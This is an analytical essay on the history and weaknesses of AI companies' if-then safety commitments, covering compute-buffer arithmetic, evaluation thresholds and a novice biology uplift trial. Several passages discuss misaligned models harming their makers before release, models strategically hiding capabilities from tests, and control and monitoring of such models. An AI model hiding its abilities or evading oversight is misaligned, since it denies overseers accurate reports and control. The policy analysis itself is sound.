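A defender who answered Campos agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but said the real disagreement was whether they made better regulation more or less likely. He expected AI's growing economic importance to give lawmakers repeated chances to improve on a weak start. Campos expected companies to lobby for the weak version and officials to accept it because they could not easily assess the details that set it apart. Campos also asked for an example, from any industry, of a weak framework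 that had become much stronger within five years. The example he could think of was aviation, which improved over decades after repeated crashes, and the defender's reply did not give another.

### A tenfold reduction?

The advocate who had been refining the idea estimated that a very good responsible scaling policy, implemented effectively, might cut the risk by a factor of ten, but he did not find the remaining risk comforting. He wrote that it was reasonable to say private companies were not "responsible" if they imposed a 1% risk of extinction on everyone else.

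One commenter called the tenfold figure wild. He thought outcomes depend largely on how hard alignment turns out to be, which no policy can change. If it is easy, most developers will manage it without the policy. If it is extremely hard, even perfect tests would probably lead only to a pause of a few years, which is not enough time to solve it.

The advocate replied that a good policy would demand a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult, and that he was assuming international regulation, not voluntary adoption. He argued that with leading developers halted and years of experience studying dangerous systems, anyone who claimed to have solved the problem would face intense scrutiny. He thought careful efforts might put a thousand times as much work into safety as careless ones, and that with a good enough understanding of the risk there was perhaps an even chance of holding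 off development for many years. He worried mainly that people would fail to act on a warning, and much less that none would come.

The commenter had thought that such policies might reduce the risk by a factor of about 1.15, and now raised that to about 1.25. This meant removing 20% of the risk instead of 13%, whereas a tenfold reduction would remove 90%. Part of the gap between him and the advocate came from the phrase "very good". The commenter had at first taken it to mean roughly the best policies one could realistically hope for, while the advocate was assuming a level of political will closer to what a global moratorium would need. Nobody in this exchange claimed that the policies companies had actually published would reduce the risk tenfold.

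### When leaving part of the plan for later is reasonable

These disputes turn on when a developer can sensibly leave its safeguards unbuilt. Suppose that the developer starts to build a safeguard only when a test gives warning. The warning comes W months from now, the safeguard takes B months to build, and the model becomes dangerous in D months. If W + B is no greater than D, waiting does no harm. If it is greater, the developer has to stop for at least the difference, W + B − D. Deferral is therefore a plan, and not merely a postponement, under four conditions:

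1. A measurable warning comes before the harm does.
2. The developer's tests detect it when it comes.
3. Someone knows what safeguards would be adequate, and the developer can build them in the time between the warning and the danger.
4. The developer keeps its promise to stop even when stopping is costly.

The promise is never triggered if there is no warning, or if tests cannot detect it. If the safeguards are unknown or slow to build, the developer has to stop instead, and if it will not stop, the promise has no effect. The tenfold estimate depends on all four conditions. Its author was confident about the warning because he thought it well over 90% likely that AI systems would reach Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold before an irreversible catastrophe.

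Warning signs, the tests meant to detect them and the safeguards are all harder to rely on against misalignment than against misuse. A terrorist can misuse a model only after the company releases it or loses control of its weights, and must then obtain materials and do laboratory work. The company can run its tests before any of this begins. A model acting against its makers' intentions could do harm even before release, during training, testing or internal use. One commenter thought a sufficiently capable model would kill everyone before anyone had finished writing the evaluation report. Others expected dangerous abilities to develop gradually enough for testers to notice them, but they had no comparable system to judge from.

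Hubinger distinguished capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it were trying, from safety evaluations, which test under what circumstances it would try. He considered capabilities evaluations reliable if testers engineered them carefully and fine-tuned the model to bring out its abilities. For misuse, these evaluations give a developer most of what it needs, because the malicious user supplies the intention. Once a model can do serious harm on its own, the developer also has to know whether it would, and Hubinger accepted that no adequate test of this existed for models capable of taking over.

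A critic questioned even the tests of ability. Users might find better techniques than the testers had, and the tests are reliable only if the model is not strategically hiding what it can do. The critic did not expect models to do this soon, but thought the first case would come as a surprise.

The kinds of safeguards needed against misuse are at least familiar, even if engineers cannot yet make them strong enough, and a company that fails can keep the model private. Keeping a misaligned model private gives much less protection, because the model may endanger the company itself. One researcher who worked on the problem suggested a partial solution, in which developers would restrict and monitor a model so closely that it could not do catastrophic harm even if it tried. He thought this might hold the yearly risk of catastrophe to between 1% and 5% for models of about human ability, which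 he called barely acceptable, while the models sped up research on a better solution. His proposal would give developers something to build when a model reached the threshold, but he offered it only for models around the human level.

### The warning time in months

A safety buffer gives the developer warning time, but companies state it as a multiple of effective compute. Converting that multiple into months, the unit engineers plan in, requires an estimate of how fast effective compute is growing.

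The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Algorithms have also improved. Using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x.

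Multiplying 5x by 3x gives growth in effective compute of about 15x a year, which is an illustrative figure, not a measurement. At that rate, a buffer of size F lasts 12 × ln F / ln 15 months. Anthropic's 6x buffer would last about eight months, and the 1.5x margin that its testing schedule left in the worst case would last less than two. The table also shows the results if the growth rates are both at the low end or both at the high end of their intervals.

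| Growth in effective compute per year | A 6x buffer lasts | A 1.5x margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| About 7x (both rates low) | 11 months | 2.5 months |
| 15x (illustrative) | 8 months | 1.8 months |
| About 32x (both rates high) | 6 months | 1.4 months |

Even at the slowest growth rate, a developer has less than a year, while Anthropic guesses that ASL-4 security would take several years of planning. To leave enough time for a safeguard that takes *t* years to build, a developer needs a margin of 15 raised to the power *t*. Because a model can gain almost 4x between tests on Anthropic's schedule, the buffer must be four times larger than that to guarantee the margin.

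| Time needed to build the safeguard | Margin needed | Buffer needed, with tests every 4x |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4x | 15x |
| 1 year | 15x | 60x |
| 2 years | 225x | 900x |
| 3 years | 3,375x | 13,500x |

A buffer of 900x would be of little use, because the warning would have to trigger for models so far below the dangerous level that they might show no trace of the ability in question. A developer who wanted two years' notice would in practice have to start on the safeguard before any test suggested a need for it, which is most of what critics asking for a plan want.

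The growth rate is less steady than the formula implies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a different method, combining results from 38 tests, and found algorithmic gains somewhat higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older design to the transformer, on which modern language models rely. It also found much smaller gains in small models than in large ones. If progress comes in such jumps, a buffer might last for years in a quiet period and disappear almost at once after a breakthrough. AI itself could also speed up progress, since companies may automate algorithmic research relatively early, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*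 (2025) points out.

A single developer's effective compute also doesn't grow smoothly along the industry's trend. A company that trains a model with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor passes through a 6x buffer in a single run. Eight months is therefore a rough estimate of the notice a developer gets between generations of models, and the actual notice could be much shorter.

### What a long pause would cost

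A developer that runs short of time can still pause. If a safeguard takes three years to build and the warning comes eight months ahead, the developer has to pause for 28 months. At 15x a year, rivals who kept to the trend would by then have increased their effective compute by a factor of about 550. Some of them might have to pause too, but only if they had made similar promises and kept them. The longer safeguards take, the more the arrangement depends on a company's willingness to fall behind.

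Voluntary promises do little to bind a company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several arrangements for governing AI and finds that the frontier companies' commitments have the weakest institutional design. There is no forum in which the companies must justify their safety decisions, and no outside body takes over if their internal governance fails. Rivals that spend less on safety can also undercut a company that spends more.

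After Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the old version "obviously unworkable" given what the company was trying to do, and said it should never have published it (quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). He thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should be held accountable for breaking a promise. If he is right that the policy was unworkable, the company could have foreseen that it would not keep the promise, and its failure began when it made the promise.

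### The trouble with waiting for evidence

A later objection concerns evidence. Several politicians, investors and academics argued that governments should wait for good evidence of the risks before regulating AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023. Researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure, and a good record can mislead, as it did when the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it. The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

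The argument is about governments, but it also applies to if-then commitments. A company that will act only when a test shows danger is also waiting for evidence, and it produces most of that evidence itself. Supporters can partly answer that a commitment to test on a fixed schedule obliges the company to look for danger, whereas the tobacco companies' calls for proof obliged them to do nothing. The wording of the "if" also matters, because missing evidence favours carrying on if safeguards apply only once a test shows that a model is dangerous, but favours caution if they apply unless the developer can rule the danger out.

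Casper and colleagues accepted that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with its systems. But they thought it was a reason to immediately adopt process rules, which govern how developers work and what they must document. They listed 15 such measures, including registering frontier models with the government, commissioning independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine fully in place, while the United States and Britain each had only one, a government AI institute.

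They answered the complaint that this would burden developers by saying that the leading companies had already promised to do the most demanding items. They also said the documents would lead to stricter rules later, as some feared, only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers. They wanted the documentation to be compulsory because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down their products' dangers, in case the documents surface in court. A developer has a similar reason not to test too hard when a bad result would oblige it to stop.

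## 2024: other companies adopt the idea and it gets its name

The name "if-then commitment" comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) urged governments to prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems, and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities. Because such laws would take time, they wanted the major AI companies to "promptly lay out 'if-then' commitments" in the meantime. These are specific safety measures that a company will take if it finds specific red-line capabilities in its systems. The paper went online in October 2023, and *Science* published it on 20 May 2024. Karnofsky used the phrase in the title of a paper that September, and in his acknowledgements he credited it to another paper, apparently this one.

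The 25 authors wanted laws to work the same way. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. Until then, outsiders would scrutinise the companies' promises, and regulators would draw on the best ones to write standards for everyone.

Bengio and colleagues also recommended large safety margins, because tests cannot reliably show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They wanted the permanent system to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to make a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence and falsifiable claims, that an AI system will not cross the red lines.

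### Sixteen companies sign in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the day after *Science* published the paper, sixteen companies made a conditional promise at an international AI summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would name the thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it, explain how the company had chosen them, and say what it would do if a model reached them.

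In the strongest clause of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, first author of the *Science* paper, welcomed the promise to halt models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

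The Seoul thresholds are based on the risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards, whereas METR and Anthropic had based theirs on what a model can do. This is close to what Campos had asked for the previous autumn, when he complained that companies never stated how much risk they would accept. But each company would choose its own limit and judge whether a model exceeded it, with input from its home government "as appropriate". According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes*, 27 nations agreed as the summit closed to develop shared thresholds. These could take the choice of limit away from the companies.

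### Karnofsky's worked example

A company that signs such a promise still has to work out what would trigger it and what the company would then have to do. Karnofsky did this for an AI weapons adviser, an example he invented so that commercial and legal concerns would not shape the wording. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

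His threshold is a model that would give a malicious person a substantial chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack. In his notes, he wrote that this person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise or experience. A substantial chance might be anything above 10%. He left open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offered the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

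Karnofsky also considered how a developer could tell whether its two safeguards, blocking the advice and protecting the weights, were good enough. To check the first, a red team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to extract dangerous help and approves the safeguard only if those attempts fail. The second is harder to specify, because a single weakness can defeat an otherwise strong security system. Karnofsky pointed to guidelines from the research organisation RAND on the protection needed against different kinds of attacker.

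His tests for the threshold range from an ideal experiment that nobody could safely run to quick questions about chemistry and biology. The tests in between are laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute and trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model. These trials could also test the theory behind the example, because if participants with an expert adviser did little better than a control group without one, the danger might be exaggerated.

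Testers could use Karnofsky's figures to estimate how many participants a laboratory trial with a harmless substitute task would need. If 29 novices tried a harmless equivalent of the whole task with the model's help and all failed, testers could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 10%, because 0.9 to the power 29 is about 0.047. If one succeeded, testers would need 46 participants to draw the same conclusion. This assumes that the participants resemble the attackers in the example and that the substitute task is as hard as the real one.

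At $50,000 each, 29 participants would cost about $1.5 million, which a leading developer can easily afford. Time is a bigger problem, because giving them the full six months would use up most of the roughly eight months that a sixfold safety buffer lasts when effective compute grows 15x a year. Developers therefore have good reason to rely on quick question tests, which can provide reassurance only as long as models do badly on them.

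*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed "limit evals" for when models start to do well on tests. These are the hardest tests that someone could in principle run within about a year. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, the developer would have no practical way left to show that it lacked the dangerous ability, and should act as if it might well have it. Designers could also work backwards from a limit eval to simpler tests. If a model would need some simpler skill to pass the limit eval, failing a test of that skill is evidence that the model is safe in this respect.

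The same paper suggests six thresholds. A model would cross one if it could:

- advise a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction;
- help a state programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- make professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, far more effective for the money;
- greatly strengthen such a state's cyber operations;
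- greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable new software vulnerabilities;
- automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

Karnofsky chose dangers that had a non-trivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He also required that the safeguards be hard to build, since a company can adopt easy ones without waiting for a threshold.

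### What the companies' texts require

By the time Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a detailed framework. He thought all three overlapped significantly with his example, but they differ in how much the company decides in advance.

OpenAI's trial framework of December 2023 tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. It would use the first score to decide how well to protect the model's weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. OpenAI (2025) restated both limits in a February 2025 update, two months before it revised the framework.

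A forecast could also trigger the rules. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique and calculate that the next model will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops developing that model until it has safeguards that would bring the score down. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time than waiting for a failed test. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* praised OpenAI for tying its decisions to risk assessments "in a prespecified way", although its writer hoped the finished version would have lower thresholds.

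OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, would make the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, but leadership could act without it. OpenAI told the group to treat a pause as a last resort. The board could reverse any decision. OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how it would hold up under the pressures of its own business.

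Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The framework defined seven "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. It described five grades of security and four grades of deployment safeguards, but did not match them to the capability levels. When a model reached a warning threshold, the company would "formulate a response plan". If safeguards were not ready, it would put further work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests.

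Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have paused training while it investigated an alarming result, unless it already had the next level's security in place. Google DeepMind could run more tests instead of pausing.

Google DeepMind's testing schedule also left a smaller safety margin than Anthropic's. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, with tests that gave warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If a model narrowly missed the warning line at one test, it would reach the dangerous level just as the next test fell due. Under Anthropic's schedule, the next test would fall due while the model was still a factor of 1.5 below that level.

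The table compares the three texts and the Seoul commitments.

| Text | Threshold | Required safeguards | Wording on pauses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | AI Safety Levels, based on dangerous capabilities | Listed for ASL-3; not yet defined for ASL-4 | Pause scaling or delay deployment if safety measures fall behind | Anthropic's staff judge the tests; the board approves changes to the policy |
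| OpenAI, December 2023 | "High" or "critical" in any of four risk areas | Anything that lowers the score to "medium" for deployment or "high" for development; stronger security from "high" | No deployment, or no further development, until the score is low enough | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Seven critical capability levels | Graded options that the company will match to the levels later | Put work on hold "or implement additional protocols" | Not stated |
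| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A level of remaining risk that each company considers intolerable | Each company will describe its own | No development or deployment "at all" if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Each company, with outside input |

One way to identify a true if-then rule is to ask whether an outsider who knew the test results could say what the company had to do next. For an ASL-3 model, the outsider could read Anthropic's list of measures. For a model that OpenAI scored "high", the outsider would know that the company could not release it until safeguards had lowered the score, but not which safeguards. Both are if-then rules. For a model that reached one of Google DeepMind's warning thresholds, the outsider would know only that the company was writing a plan and would apply whatever safeguards it considered appropriate, which left most of the "then" to its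 later judgement. The Seoul clause is strict, but it could not bind a company until that company had published a threshold.

OpenAI's rule has an advantage over Anthropic's list because it required safeguards to work, whereas a company can complete a list of measures and still have an unsafe model. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the company tests its own safeguards. At the "critical" level, OpenAI also required dependable evidence that a model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to, which no known test could provide. If OpenAI followed this rule, it would have to stop development when a model reached that level and wait for a research breakthrough.

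### Judging a rough draft

Karnofsky listed the limits of if-then commitments himself:

- They are very new, and many of the tests and safeguards may look ill-conceived after a year or two. If dangerous capabilities arrive soon, the commitments may not be ready to contain them.
- Voluntary promises alone will not be enough, as METR had also warned, and careless developers may overtake careful ones. Capabilities also get cheaper, which brings in developers who have promised nothing.
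- Testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so the approach cannot be cautious enough for people who think the risk is huge and close.
- It is hard to know in advance whether a particular risk outweighs the benefits of the technology.
- Commitments suit dangers that people can prevent beforehand. They suit harms that build up through many small incidents much less well.
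- The risks that researchers study today may not be the ones that matter most, although some safeguards, such as protecting weights, help against many risks.

Admitting that commitments may not be ready in time means accepting much of the planning critique. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, answered that the alternative, developing mature risk management first, is slower and could take decades, while AI companies are not delaying their products until it arrives. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risks of a limited set of accidents, but AI poses a wider and vaguer range of dangers, and nobody can study the most dangerous systems before they exist. He compared the early commitments to a minimum viable product, a basic first version released to learn from. He thought critics should pay less attention to the lack of rigour and more to how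 often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the open questions and eventually resolve them.

The comparison does not hold where a failure would be irreversible. Customers can stop using an early product they dislike, but people harmed when an early safeguard fails may never have agreed to the experiment. Karnofsky's approach is safe only if companies improve their commitments before their models become dangerous. The number of revisions also does not show whether each one strengthened or weakened the framework, and a company can close an open question by giving up on it.

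According to his papers, the companies had to decide quickly what their thresholds meant. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological weapons was a model capable of "significantly enabling" a non-expert, and OpenAI's was "meaningfully improved assistance". This vagueness did little harm in 2024, because a model that fails easy tests is far below the threshold on almost any reading. Once a model passes the easy tests, the company has to decide what "significantly" means when a strict reading would delay its product.

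### The Google DeepMind and Meta texts in force in 2026

Google DeepMind did well by Karnofsky's first measure. Its website lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, about one every eight months. The company also addressed much of what its first version had left open. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats and the risk of misaligned AI, which the first version had deferred. It also recommends security levels for models that reach particular thresholds, and adds "tracked capability levels" to catch significant risks below the critical ones.

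Google DeepMind has only partly moved towards a fixed rule for how it responds when a model reaches a threshold. It says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches the threshold. For misuse, it assesses deployment safeguards only before external deployment, when it decides whether they have made the risk acceptable. Further development requires adequate security, but the company can judge a model's existing security adequate even if it falls below the recommended level, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. It can also waive the recommended level if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

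When deciding whether to deploy a model, Google DeepMind may also consider whether publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If so, its own model would probably add little risk. Anthropic ruled out this comparison for its own models in 2023. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer used it, the least careful one could lower the standard for all. Google DeepMind also says that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

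A commentary on the new version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement overall but criticises its thin governance section, continued reliance on internal judgement and limited outside accountability.

On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced its original framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework covers chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta tests models before and after it adds safeguards, as OpenAI had proposed in 2023, and deploys them only if they meet the framework's standards. It also promises reports that explain each decision and disclose where its tests fell short. The first, *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, describes the evidence and internal process behind the release of the Muse Spark model.

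Meta's announced rule sets a condition on deployment, and the announcement does not mention pausing training. A deployment rule covers most of the danger from a model whose weights Meta intends to publish, because the company loses control of the weights when it publishes them. If Meta keeps a model on its own computers, the rule does little to prevent theft or any harm the model might do during training or internal use.

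## From May 2025: the first thresholds are reached and prove hard to measure

For its first year and a half, ASL-3 described safeguards for a kind of model that Anthropic had not yet built. The company first applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, but according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it "could not rule out the need", so it adopted the safeguards as a precaution and continued testing.

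By then Anthropic had restated its threshold for weapons. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic measured that help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023.

The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started early. It had judged that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell far enough below the threshold, but it expected that a successor might not. To prevent misuse, it trained classifiers, separate models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. To prevent theft, it set up more than 100 security controls, which it described in its announcement. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems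 that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that copying them at the limited speed would give the company time to notice. Anthropic had also just made its security standard easier to meet by rewording it.

### Ruling out a danger and showing it

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of capability evaluation. Any model with the dangerous ability should pass a rule-out test, so failing one is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it is good evidence that the model has the ability. Rule-in tests usually need human volunteers and take much more work, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

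A model can do too well on the tests meant to rule out a dangerous capability, yet not well enough on the tests meant to confirm it. The developer then cannot say that the model is safe or show that it is dangerous. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 14 May 2025, if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. In a footnote, Anthropic warned that this might go on for a substantial period.

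In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Claude Opus 4. The system card gives several of the thresholds Anthropic had set, along with the results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model the company released at the same time under ASL-2.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
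|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of volunteers' bioweapon plans, with the model compared with without it | Acceptable up to 2.8x; significant extra risk from 5x | 2.53x | 1.70x |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above | Above |
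| Questions about bioweapons | Matches or beats experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

No stated rule combined these results into a verdict. Claude Opus 4 passed the rule-in line on one task, fell between the lines on another and scored far below the rule-in line on the questions about bioweapons, which Anthropic considered unreliable because people had graded them by hand. In the trial with volunteers, its result of 2.53x was under the 2.8x that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company thought this was too close for it to rule out the danger. Claude Sonnet 4 fell between the lines on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's scheme called for further evaluation. Anthropic nonetheless judged it to be below the threshold, relying on the trial and the opinion of outside biosecurity experts.

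The volunteers' trial was the closest to a direct measurement. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points. At the edges of those margins, the ratio between the true averages would be 1.3x (50% to 38%) or 6.3x (76% to 12%). Neither extreme is likely, but the range covers both of Anthropic's lines.

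A perfect plan scores 100%, only four times the control group's 25%, so no model could have reached the upper line of 5x in this trial, however dangerous it was. The trial could help Anthropic rule out the danger but could not have confirmed it by that ratio.

Anyone who knew that Anthropic could not rule out the danger would have known what the company had to do next, and Anthropic did it. But an outsider could not have predicted from the scores alone that Anthropic would reach that conclusion for only one of the two models.

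### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI reached the same position in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software to carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's framework rated a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" of this ability but would treat the model as High anyway and activate the safeguards for that rating. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in Fortune (2025), said releasing the model without the safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

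OpenAI's evidence was as mixed as Anthropic's, and its results depended heavily on whom it compared the models with. On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, every model it tested beat 63%, the score that marks the top fifth of PhD experts, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, no model matched the median expert. Seven specialists who spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent saw substantial potential for it to help people who already had laboratory experience. They thought a novice would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

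The trend persuaded OpenAI. Its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold even if no single one looked important. It applied the same precaution, in nearly the same words, to its GPT-5 reasoning model in August. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution. It first used its top rating, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

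### The grey zone

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, calls the space between these two kinds of evidence the "grey zone". It starts when a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, and ends when the company can make a case that the risk is high which would convince most people. He thinks this zone may be vast. In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from models like Claude Opus 4 was high, despite significant efforts to find out, including a well-funded randomised trial.

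This undermined an assumption in the 2023 proposals. METR had imagined that a company in trouble would tell governments that its models posed immediate catastrophic risks. Karnofsky, who worked on that proposal, now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough for a campaign for worldwide action to succeed. A company that can neither confirm nor rule out such risks can't make that announcement. Karnofsky fears that if it paused alone, people would mostly see the pause as a false alarm.

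The grey zone is a problem only for the side that has to prove its case. If the burden of proof lies on the developer, as critics wanted in 2023, a product in the grey zone stays off the market without anyone having to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic adopted that rule for its own safeguards. Karnofsky worries about governments and rivals, which generally want proof of danger before they slow down. Those critics would say that the grey zone is the best reason to change that attitude.

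### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic acknowledged that trials based on text provide much weaker evidence than the real task of making a weapon, which also requires practical skill, materials and persistence. Even these trials were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, listed one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six.

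Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a real laboratory. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.) It is not clear whether this is the trial Karnofsky had in mind. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

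The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They had the goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included useless ones. The main measure, which the researchers had registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

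In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. The AI group did slightly worse, with a success rate 0.79 times that of the other group, but so few people succeeded that different outcomes for a handful of them could have changed the result completely.

| Successes in the AI group, out of 77 | Success rate | Ratio to the other group's 6.6% |
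|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 0.59 |
| 4 (the actual result) | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| 6 | 7.8% | 1.18 |
| 8 | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| 10 | 13.0% | 1.97 |

If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, AI would have seemed to help. Six more successes would have made it seem to double the success rate. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

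The researchers had assumed that far more people would succeed, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the success rate they actually saw, they estimate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this trial had.

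Karnofsky's illustrative threshold is a better than 10% chance of success. If the true rate for novices with AI were exactly 10%, four or fewer of 77 would succeed about 11% of the time, so this trial cannot exclude that rate at the customary 95% level. Three or fewer would succeed only about 4% of the time, so one fewer success would have let the trial exclude it. This applies to the three laboratory tasks, not to an attack, which would also require someone to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together.

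Because the main result was inconclusive, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% chance that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it calls for some caution. But other results in the trial point the same way. A larger share of the AI group grew cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did this about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

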